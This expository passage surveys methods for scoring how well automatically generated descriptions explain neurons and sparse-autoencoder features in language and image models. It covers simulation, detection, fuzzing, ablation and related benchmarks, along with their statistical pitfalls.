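For comparison, the researchers built a lookup table that stores each neuron's average activation on every token and uses that average as the prediction. The table ignores context, so it predicts the same activation for "stop" in "don't stop" and in "bus stop". In another baseline, GPT-4 wrote its description from the top entries in the table instead of from excerpts. These baselines show how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the current token alone. The lookup table is hard to beat because GPT-2 has about 50,000 different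 tokens, so the table can hold tens of thousands of numbers for a single neuron, while the simulator has only a short phrase.

Paid contractors also wrote descriptions. OpenAI concluded that these were better than GPT-4's, though Cunningham and colleagues describe the two as very close in average quality. The human descriptions scored low too, so the poor results are mainly due either to neurons that have no short description or to a simulator that fails to make good use of one, rather than to a weak explainer. GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating neurons, so some good descriptions probably scored lower than they deserved.

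A better description does raise the score. OpenAI improved its results by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, check the neuron's activations on them and revise the description. Lee and colleagues changed only the format of the excerpts given to the explainer, showing the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens instead of an activation beside every token. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated descriptions without knowing which format had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, neither the scores nor the ratings differed significantly between formats.

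The same experiment shows that a high score can depend partly on luck or on the particular simulator. Lee and colleagues picked neurons whose published scores were above 0.35, had GPT-4 write new descriptions using OpenAI's original format, and scored those descriptions. The average was only 0.23. Their simulator was weaker and OpenAI had refined its published descriptions, but some decline would also be expected because the neurons were picked for their high scores.

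### Checking the score against other evidence

OpenAI compared the correlation with a score based on what a neuron does. In ablation scoring, researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the network is running and see how much its predictions of the next token change. They repeat this with the neuron held at its average activation. The score is

1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

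The researchers measured each change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the average activation changed the predictions by 0.010 and the simulated activations changed them by 0.004, the ablation score would be 0.6. A simulation that changes the predictions as much as the average does scores zero, and one that changes them more gets a negative score. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation after finding that it was a reasonable proxy. People also tended to prefer the descriptions that scored higher, which makes it unlikely that the descriptions encoded information in a form that GPT-4 could use but people couldn't follow.

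Huang and colleagues tested the best descriptions more strictly. They took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description, and checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another.

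The descriptions did far better than descriptions taken from other neurons, with an F1 of 0.56 compared with zero. The low recall is less serious than it looks, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's score depends mostly on large activations. A description can be right about the large activations and wrong about the rest. The low precision is a bigger problem. More than a third of the words and phrases that fit the descriptions left the neurons inactive, and testing on ten excerpts rarely reveals such mistakes. Huang and colleagues also changed the activations directly and found no evidence that the neurons carry the described concepts to the network's output.

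Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of the neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range leaves little room for a correlation, so this result doesn't show that the score is useless in general. But a score of 0.95 is no reason to trust a description more than one that scored 0.82.

### Searching for directions that score well

If neurons are hard to describe because they mix several concepts, some other direction in the same layer might be easier. OpenAI looked for such directions by adjusting them to raise the score:

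1. Start with a random direction, which is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons.
2. Have GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations.
3. Keep the simulated activations fixed and change the weights so that the direction's real activations correlate better with them.
4. Write a new description of the changed direction and repeat.

In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 1.5% of the neurons scored that high.

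The experiment shows that the layer contains directions with much simpler descriptions than its neurons have. But the search adjusts the direction to fit the description, so a high score is partly a result of that adjustment. As with the combinations of units in Net2Vec, the network may never use these directions. The search also can't break a layer down into a complete set of parts. Sparse autoencoders can, and they are trained without the interpretability score.

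### Moving the test to sparse autoencoders

Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's procedure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In each layer they scored 150 features from the autoencoder and 150 from each of four alternatives:

- the individual numbers in the residual stream;
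- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as far as possible from a bell curve.

Cunningham et al. (2023) recorded each feature's activations on 50,000 excerpts of 64 tokens. GPT-4 wrote a description of the feature from five of the 20 excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then used the description to simulate the feature on five other strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The test therefore concentrated on the top 0.04% of excerpts.

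The autoencoders' features scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. Their advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the advantage had almost disappeared in the final layer. Individual dimensions of the residual stream scored no better than random directions.

Random-only scores were much lower for every method, as OpenAI had also found, but the autoencoders' features still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries of different sizes. Even one with half as many features as the residual stream has dimensions scored well, so the advantage does not depend on having more features than dimensions.

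In the feed-forward layers, where neurons are the natural comparison, many of the autoencoders' features scored higher than the neurons, but many others were never active. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to test. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature that varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts, so the averages exclude features that were rarely or never active.

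Bricken and colleagues wanted to test the whole range of activations because they had seen neurons that looked monosemantic in their strongest examples but responded to unrelated things at lower activations. They divided each feature's range into intervals and had one of the paper's authors rate examples from each interval separately. The rater did not know whether an example came from a neuron or the autoencoder. A 14-point rubric covered how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how well the examples fitted it, how specific it was, and whether it made sense of the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next.

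The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder features. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the autoencoder's features and 0 for the neurons, which means the rater could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. This gap is too large to be mainly a matter of taste, but the scores come from only one person, and a rater who knows the field may be able to guess which examples come from neurons.

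Bricken and colleagues also ran an automated test, with Anthropic's Claude as both explainer and simulator. For each feature, Claude predicted activations on 60 excerpts of nine tokens, half of them spread across the feature's active range. The score was the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the activations instead of their size, so a few very high values can't dominate it. Claude's predictions were again much better for the autoencoder's features than for neurons. Claude also used the same descriptions to predict which tokens a feature makes more likely to come next, and was right 74% of the time for the autoencoder's features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

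Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took the approach to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read excerpts on which a feature was active and rate how well each excerpt fitted the description:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
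| 0 | The concept has nothing to do with the excerpt |
| 1 | The concept is only vaguely related, or appears far from the active tokens |
| 2 | The concept is loosely related to the active tokens, or appears near them |
| 3 | The concept clearly matches the active tokens |

They first rated a few features picked for their clear meanings, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations almost always received a 3, while weak ones often received less. They then compared randomly chosen features with neurons, and the autoencoder's features did significantly better on both this rating and simulation scoring. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the dictionary was not just a relabelling of the neurons.

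The rating is a graded form of recall and does not measure precision, because Claude 3 Opus received only excerpts on which the feature was active.

In all three studies, the autoencoders' features were easier to describe than neurons or other directions tested in the same way, at least outside the last layers of Pythia-70M. The studies used different language models, different parts of the activation range and different judges, so this is strong evidence for the comparison, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular description is right. For example, Cunningham and colleagues list a feature described as "legal terms and court case references" with a score of only 0.19.

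High average scores also don't show that a dictionary captures most of what a network does. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. Interpretability scores don't reflect this loss because they are computed only for the features the autoencoder found.

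The average also weights every feature equally, although some contribute far more than others. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Zhang and Wang also found that the features contributing most were systematically less interpretable than the rest. An autoencoder can therefore have a high average score even if the features that matter most in a typical explanation are its least interpretable.

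### Why sparse features are easier to score

Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep most features inactive, and this alone makes a high score easier to get. For example, two features in a top-and-random test with 640 tokens might both reach 10 on the same five tokens, while the simulator predicts 10 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. If the first feature is inactive on the other 635 tokens, the predictions are perfect and it scores 1. If the second feature switches unpredictably between 0 and 4 on those tokens, with about half at each level, it scores 0.33, even though the simulator predicts its strongest activations just as well.

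The lower score is reasonable because the description leaves most of the second feature's behaviour unexplained, but the meaning of the feature's strongest activations may be just as clear. Many neurons and nearly all random directions resemble the second feature. Cunningham and colleagues set the negative activations of random directions to zero, but such a direction would still be active on roughly half of all tokens. Comparing neurons or random directions with sparse features therefore conflates how clear a feature's meaning is with how often the feature is active.

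Cunningham and colleagues tested whether sparsity explains why sparse autoencoder features score higher than PCA and ICA directions. They limited how many PCA and ICA directions could be active on any token, matching the average number in a sparse autoencoder. This accounted for only a small part of the difference in scores. Among the autoencoders' own features, those with more lopsided activations, with many low values and a few very high ones, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

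Scoring on random excerpts puts sparse features at a disadvantage. A rarely active feature may have only one or two weak activations in the whole test, and the simulator can hardly predict them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think random-only scores underrate sparse autoencoders compared with the alternatives.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the effect also reverses when the score records only whether a feature is active. Some of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small had 2,048 features, of which exactly 512 were active on each token. Many features were active almost all the time, so a description that fits nearly any text would have high precision and high recall without explaining why the activation is high on one token and low on another. A correlation would expose the problem, since the predictions would hardly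 vary.

### "Stop" and "don't stop"

The feature in the twelve-token example is based on a real neuron. Leo Gao found it while working on OpenAI's 2023 project and noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. The neuron activates on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still scores high. Gao and colleagues later concluded that simulation scoring depends disproportionately on recall. As with the description "year 2000 and 2001", five random excerpts will rarely include a case that shows the description is too broad.

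Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow. A larger dictionary has more specific features, which are easier to describe too broadly.

The obvious remedy is to test the description on far more text, but having GPT-4 simulate every token was too expensive. Gao and colleagues turned instead to an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a 2023 method by Alex Foote and colleagues whose descriptions are patterns of tokens instead of sentences. A program builds them in four steps:

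1. Take up to 16 random excerpts on which the feature is active.
2. Cut tokens from the start of each excerpt to find the shortest ending that still activates the feature at least half as strongly.
3. Replace each remaining token in turn with a blank. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard that matches any token.
4. Check whether the feature depends on the position in the text by adding a blank at the start.

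For the feature in the example, the result might be the pattern "don 't stop". Computers can search large amounts of text for such patterns with little computation, so researchers can measure precision as well as recall. They measure recall on another 16 excerpts that activate the feature. The program picks excerpts at random from all those that activate the feature, so the result reflects the feature's ordinary activations as well as its strongest ones.

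The scores varied widely. Gao and colleagues show one feature whose patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another with 0.06 and 0.05. Dictionaries with more features, and with fewer active at once, were generally easier to describe. Scores also differed between TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the highest activations on each token, and the older ReLU design, which allows any number of weak ones. TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU autoencoders and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the older design produces more spurious weak activations.

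A low N2G score is hard to interpret because a pattern of tokens can't express an idea such as "sarcasm" or "text about property law". A feature with a clear meaning may therefore score badly if people can express that meaning in many different words. N2G probably also favours features that respond to fixed phrases, which may partly explain why sparser dictionaries do well on it.

Gao and colleagues also tested all of a dictionary's descriptions together. They used the N2G patterns to predict every feature's activation, reconstructed the network's activations from those predictions, and measured how well GPT-2 small could still predict the next token. This measures false positives and missed activations on the same scale, by how much they worsen the network's predictions. It also weights features more heavily if they are active more often. The patterns preserved more of the network's performance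 than a simple baseline that explained only pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser dictionaries preserved more than smaller, denser ones. They acknowledge, however, that many randomly chosen activations do not fit a single clear meaning, especially in the dictionary of 16 million features they trained on GPT-4.

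## Detection, fuzzing and other yes-or-no scores

Token patterns take little compute to check but cannot express most ideas. EleutherAI's researchers kept descriptions in ordinary language and gave the scorer an easier task. It answers a yes-or-no question about a whole excerpt instead of predicting a number for every token.

Yes-or-no tests take far less computation than simulation. To test a description on five excerpts, EleutherAI needed about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens for simulation, but only about 780 and 12 for a yes-or-no test. At July 2024 prices, testing descriptions of a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 with yes-or-no questions.

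Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and estimated the cost of testing 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each. Detection and fuzzing are the two main yes-or-no tests.

| Method | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
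| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulating all tokens at once requires probabilities that the providers of the best commercial models do not reveal, so anyone using those models has to simulate one token at a time. Yes-or-no tests also work with a less capable scorer. Llama, which anyone can download, gave detection and fuzzing scores similar to Claude's, but its simulation scores were lower. The practical choice may therefore be between detection with Llama for $588 and simulation with Claude for $219,100, about 370 times as much.

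Paulo and colleagues argue that ignoring how strongly a feature activates loses little information. A sparse feature is inactive on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active. They treat a description as a classifier that should separate excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't.

### Four ways to test a description

Paulo and colleagues typically use 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 inactive ones. They test the description in four ways.

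| Method | What the scorer receives with the description | What it returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Five whole excerpts | Yes or no for each excerpt | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | Five excerpts with some tokens marked | Whether all the marked tokens fit, for each excerpt | Share of correct answers |
| Surprisal | One excerpt | How much the description raises the excerpt's probability | AUC |
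| Embedding | One excerpt | How similar the excerpt is to the description | AUC |

Detection tests whether a description picks out the right texts. If the description is "words for positions in American football", the scorer should say yes to a sentence about a tight end, wherever in the sentence the feature is active. Fuzzing tests whether the description picks out the right tokens, so the scorer should say yes if the marked words are "tight end", but no if they are "about" and "men" in a sentence about football coaches.

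Researchers create the incorrect fuzzing examples in different ways. EleutherAI originally took active excerpts and marked random tokens on which the feature was inactive. The scorer did very badly on these examples, possibly because the task was too hard. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions and scores, instead marks random tokens in inactive excerpts. The scorer can then often answer correctly from the subject of the text, without knowing which tokens matter. The marks may also provide clues.

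Surprisal scoring uses a language model's ordinary ability to predict text. With x for an excerpt, z for the description and z₀ for the neutral phrase "Various unrelated sentences", the excerpt's value is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A description such as "text about banks" should make an excerpt about deposit insurance more probable but barely change the probability of one about gardening. The score is the AUC of these changes.

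Embedding scoring uses a small model, with 400 million parameters, to convert the description and the excerpts into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. Testing 100,000 features this way costs about $50. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly better scores.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which tests a description of what the feature does to the model's output.

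### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods by scoring 800 descriptions of features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

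Fuzzing and simulation scores agree well, and both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on finding the right texts, agree better with one another than with simulation. Random variation in which excerpts were chosen explains little of the disagreement. With 200 excerpts, an accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, while the middle half of detection scores in a similar experiment ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

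One feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the feature is mostly active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". When the scorer saw "is" marked, it correctly said that the word fitted the description. Without the marks, it rejected many sentences of this kind and accepted others on which the feature was inactive. The description identifies the right kind of word but barely helps predict which sentences activate the feature.

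Another feature responds to parts of web addresses. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the fuzzing scorer only had to recognize that the marked text was a web address, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

People also rated how well 81 of the descriptions fitted a total of 700 excerpts. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. The differences between the first three are too small to rank them with only 81 descriptions, but the other two are clearly weaker. Paulo and colleagues recommend using the embedding score for quick, rough comparisons, and more than one method where possible.

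Tests that take little compute also let researchers use more of the activation range, which can change which description looks best. For one feature, researchers gave the explainer only the strongest examples, and it described a buffer that separates or protects things. That description scored 0.74 on detection. When they gave it examples from the whole range, it added colloquial uses such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93.

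Descriptions based on examples from the whole range scored higher on average than those based only on the strongest examples, but not for every feature. One feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89 on detection. The description based on the whole range was about prepositions and articles instead, and it scored 0.54.

### A good score for a rare feature

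A test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts makes features look far more common than they are. Suppose a scorer accepts 95% of active excerpts and 5% of inactive ones. On a balanced test, its accuracy is 95%, and 95% of the excerpts it accepts are active.

Now suppose the feature is active on one text in a thousand. Among a million texts, the scorer accepts 950 of the 1,000 active ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 inactive ones. The share of accepted texts that are active is

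950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%

The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested has the same problem.

One text in a thousand is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of features were active on at most 200 of ten million tokens. If that text is split into 32-token excerpts, each of these features is active in fewer than one excerpt in 1,500.

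For half of the accepted texts to be active, the scorer in the example could accept only about one inactive text in 1,050. A test with 100 inactive excerpts can't measure such a low error rate. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and then only about 3% of the texts it accepts would be active.

The 5% of inactive texts in the example could fit a description that is too broad, or the scorer could be misreading a good description. The test can't distinguish these explanations. Balanced accuracy is still useful for comparing two descriptions of the same feature on the same excerpts, but it doesn't measure the precision a description would have on ordinary text.

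Random inactive excerpts are also mostly too easy to reject. Few will contain "stop", for example, so "the word stop" will still look like a precise description of the "don't stop" feature. EleutherAI tried harder examples, using excerpts that activate features with similar directions. But two similar features are sometimes active on the same text, and EleutherAI's first version did not fully account for this overlap.

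### Fourteen sequences per feature

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included a version of detection in a set of eight tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. They score 1,000 features from each autoencoder, using GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to judge them. For each feature, the judge sees 14 sequences of 128 tokens in random order:

- two that activate the feature most strongly;
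- two drawn from the other active sequences, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen;
- ten random sequences.

The judge lists the sequences that it expects to activate the feature, and the score is plain accuracy. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, answering "none" every time scores 10/14, or 0.714, and listing all 14 scores 0.286. A judge that lists four sequences and gets two right also scores 0.714, although it has found half of the active sequences. Most of the useful range therefore lies between 0.714 and 1, and an average of 0.8 is only 30% of the way from answering "none" to a perfect score.

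A judge that knew how many sequences were active could score better by always listing that many. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses the same kind of test on language models that generate text by filling in masked words. Its published prompt does not state the number of active sequences and allows the answer "None". However, the prompt's sample answer lists four numbers, and four sequences are active in each of the study's published examples, so the judge may infer the number from the sample answer. The prompt in *C²R* (2026) has nearly the same wording, with 15 sequences and a sample answer of five numbers.

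The examples in *DLM-Scope* show that plain accuracy can be misleading. One description covers single-letter variables in mathematical formulas. The judge found three of the four active sequences and wrongly listed three others, which gave a score of 0.714, the same as answering "none". Balanced accuracy would give 0.725 for the judge's answer and 0.5 for "none". Another description was about the lowercase letter "e", alone or inside a word. The judge listed all 14 sequences, which was reasonable because almost any English text contains an "e", but it scored 0.286.

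With 14 sequences, each answer changes a feature's score by 0.07, so a single feature's score is very rough. Averaging over 1,000 features removes much of this noise but not the bias in the scale.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They note that automated interpretability scores have often not distinguished between designs, and that several newer designs are often hard to tell apart across their benchmark's tests. On the automated score, however, autoencoder features scored well above neurons and PCA directions, larger dictionaries generally scored higher than smaller ones, and dictionaries with fewer active features often did better.

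Despite the designs' similar scores, Matryoshka, which learns broad and specific features together, did much better than the others on tests of whether a dictionary keeps concepts separate. One such test measures absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some of its examples because more specific features respond to them instead. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. As dictionaries grew, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, while the automated interpretability score generally rose. Choosing a dictionary by that score alone would therefore favour larger dictionaries even when they split concepts in confusing ways.

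### Testing the feature on new text

In EleutherAI's generation scoring, a language model writes ten texts that fit a feature's description, and the score is the number that activate the feature. Researchers therefore don't have to search through random text for rare cases. Like the generated images in CoSy, these texts test precision.

EleutherAI had a model write texts from 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features and found that, for a significant fraction, the texts did not activate the feature. These descriptions may leave out a necessary condition, or the model may have written poor examples. A high score can also be misleading. Given the description "the word stop", the model might happen to write "don't stop" every time, and the description would pass even if the feature did not activate on other phrases, such as "won't stop".

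The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues uses imitations of real examples instead, so a badly worded description can't cause a failure. But the test depends on the model imitating the property that the feature responds to. If the examples are all polite refusals and the feature responds only to the word "unfortunately", the model may write a polite refusal without that word, and the feature won't respond to it.

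Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give four separate scores instead of one:

- Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than other texts do.
- Responsiveness measures the same difference on existing texts that a language model has sorted by whether they fit the description.
- Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations are limited to texts that fit.
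- Faithfulness measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model's output express the described concept.

Separate scores for responsiveness and purity make it easier to see what is wrong with a description. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but the description mentions only Socrates, responsiveness can be high while purity is low. If the description is "the word stop", purity can be high because all the strong activations occur on "stop", while responsiveness is low because many texts with that word leave the feature inactive. Averaging the two scores would hide which of these mistakes the description made.

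### Giving more weight to dominant features

Zhang and Wang object to yes-or-no questions and to averaging all features equally. They point out that random excerpts may miss a rare feature altogether. This does not apply to the tests above that deliberately include excerpts where the feature is active, but those tests still ignore how strongly it activates.

Their alternative, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), has four steps:

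1. Calculate each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input.
2. Divide the features into four equal groups by dominance and sample from each group.
3. For each sampled feature, choose one example with low activation, one with medium and one with high. Give a language model the description and have it rank the three.
4. Score the feature by the share of rankings that are completely correct.

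With f for the activations, the share of feature i on input x is

|fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

Three examples can be ranked in six ways, so guessing gets the order right 17% of the time. A model that always recognised the weakest example but guessed the order of the other two would be right 50% of the time. To do much better, the model needs a description that includes information about strength, which short descriptions often leave out.

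Zhang and Wang checked the ranking test on 80 artificial features. For each, they compared the correct description with a false one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. A test that predicts activation on a ten-step scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22, which is expected because both descriptions cover the same active inputs.

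They then evaluated more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, and it persisted when they matched features by activation frequency or changed the models that wrote and judged the descriptions. But only 65% of individual autoencoders showed it, and about half would if there were no real difference.

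The gap also varies by autoencoder design. In BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active features across a batch of inputs, the most dominant quarter scored 5.9 points lower than the rest. In ordinary ReLU autoencoders the gap was 1.1 points. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed small, statistically insignificant differences in the opposite direction. Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings left too many features active in those two designs. In tests on artificial data, where they controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU had the largest gap.

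Weighting by dominance changes the overall average very little. The plain average of the four quarters is about 63.5%, and giving all the weight to the most dominant quarter would lower it by only 1.7 points. The effect could be larger for the very top features, but a quarter-by-quarter comparison can't show this. In a dictionary of 4,000 features, the ten most dominant make up only 1% of the 1,000 features in their quarter.

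Dominance is also an imperfect measure of importance. It is the share of the autoencoder's total activation that a feature supplies, and the size of a feature's activation may not match its effect on the network's next prediction.

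## Scores based on what a feature does to the model's output

Most of the scores so far measure when a feature is active, which depends on the layers before it. The effect of that activity on the output depends on the layers after it. Suppose two units always have the same activation, but the next layer multiplies the second unit's activation by zero. Any score calculated from their activations is the same for both, although only the first unit can affect the output.

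Researchers measure a feature's effects by changing its activation while the network is running and seeing how the output changes. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which holds a unit's activation at zero.

### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether image classifiers depend most on the units that respond to a single class. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

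selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then ablated one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it had a Spearman correlation of only 0.095. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though the correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that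 they had measured selectivity only for classes and that the result might not hold for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which measures accuracy on each class separately. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only 0.14 points.

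In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ablating selective units again reduced overall accuracy less than ablating other units, but it caused a larger drop in the worst-affected class. The same was true of units with a high IoU, though the pattern was weaker. The largest of 365 per-class drops will be big partly by chance. However, the researchers also ablated random combinations of units, where chance inflates the largest drop in the same way, and these drops were smaller than those from single units.

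In their 2020 revision of Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues ablated units in a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy on training images. They then ablated groups of units chosen from this ranking and tested the network on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Ablating these four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%).

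| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. Ablating the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. Units that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to have a higher IoU with some concept. This links the interpretability score to importance, but the researchers chose which units to ablate by how much accuracy fell without them, not by their IoU, so the 53.0% does not show how much a unit with a high IoU matters.

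The measurements hardly conflict, since ablating a single unit has little effect on overall accuracy in both sets of experiments. Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of selectivity. A snow detector responds to several kinds of scene, so it can have a low class selectivity and a high IoU, and be important to all of those classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found that ablating units with a high IoU also did less overall damage.

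Ablating a unit may change little because another unit carries the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They add that ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units, so it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by over 2%. A ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

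Networks can therefore classify images well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has learned. Selectivity may also matter more early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that it helps networks learn during the first passes through the training images.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

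Interventions are easier to interpret in an image generator, because the effect is visible. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic pictures. In a GAN, a unit is active before the picture exists, so the researchers calculated the IoU between its activation map and the objects in the finished picture. They then measured the average causal effect of a group of units on an object:

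effect = average amount of the object with the units forced on − average amount with the units forced off

A second network measures the amount by outlining the object in each picture.

A unit's IoU is a useful but imperfect guide to its effect on the output. In the 2020 revision, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels from pictures of churches. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. But in *GAN Dissection*, ablating units chosen for their causal effect removed more of the trees than ablating units chosen for their IoU.

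A unit's label also does not show when the unit will affect the output. In pictures of conference rooms, ablating 20 units could erase most of the people, curtains or windows, but it only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings but not to the sky or trees, because later layers suppressed the change.

Units can have a clear effect without matching any labelled object. Bau and colleagues found 20 units for which the most strongly activating pictures contained visible flaws. When they ablated these units, people preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% after ablating 20 random units.

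### Swapping one neuron's value for another

Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL match both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the model's output. Their observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the text that fits its description and on no other text. Even 300 neurons with high simulation scores averaged only 0.64 precision and 0.50 recall on this test.

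The researchers checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and excluded the rest, so faulty sentences don't explain these errors. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other descriptions.

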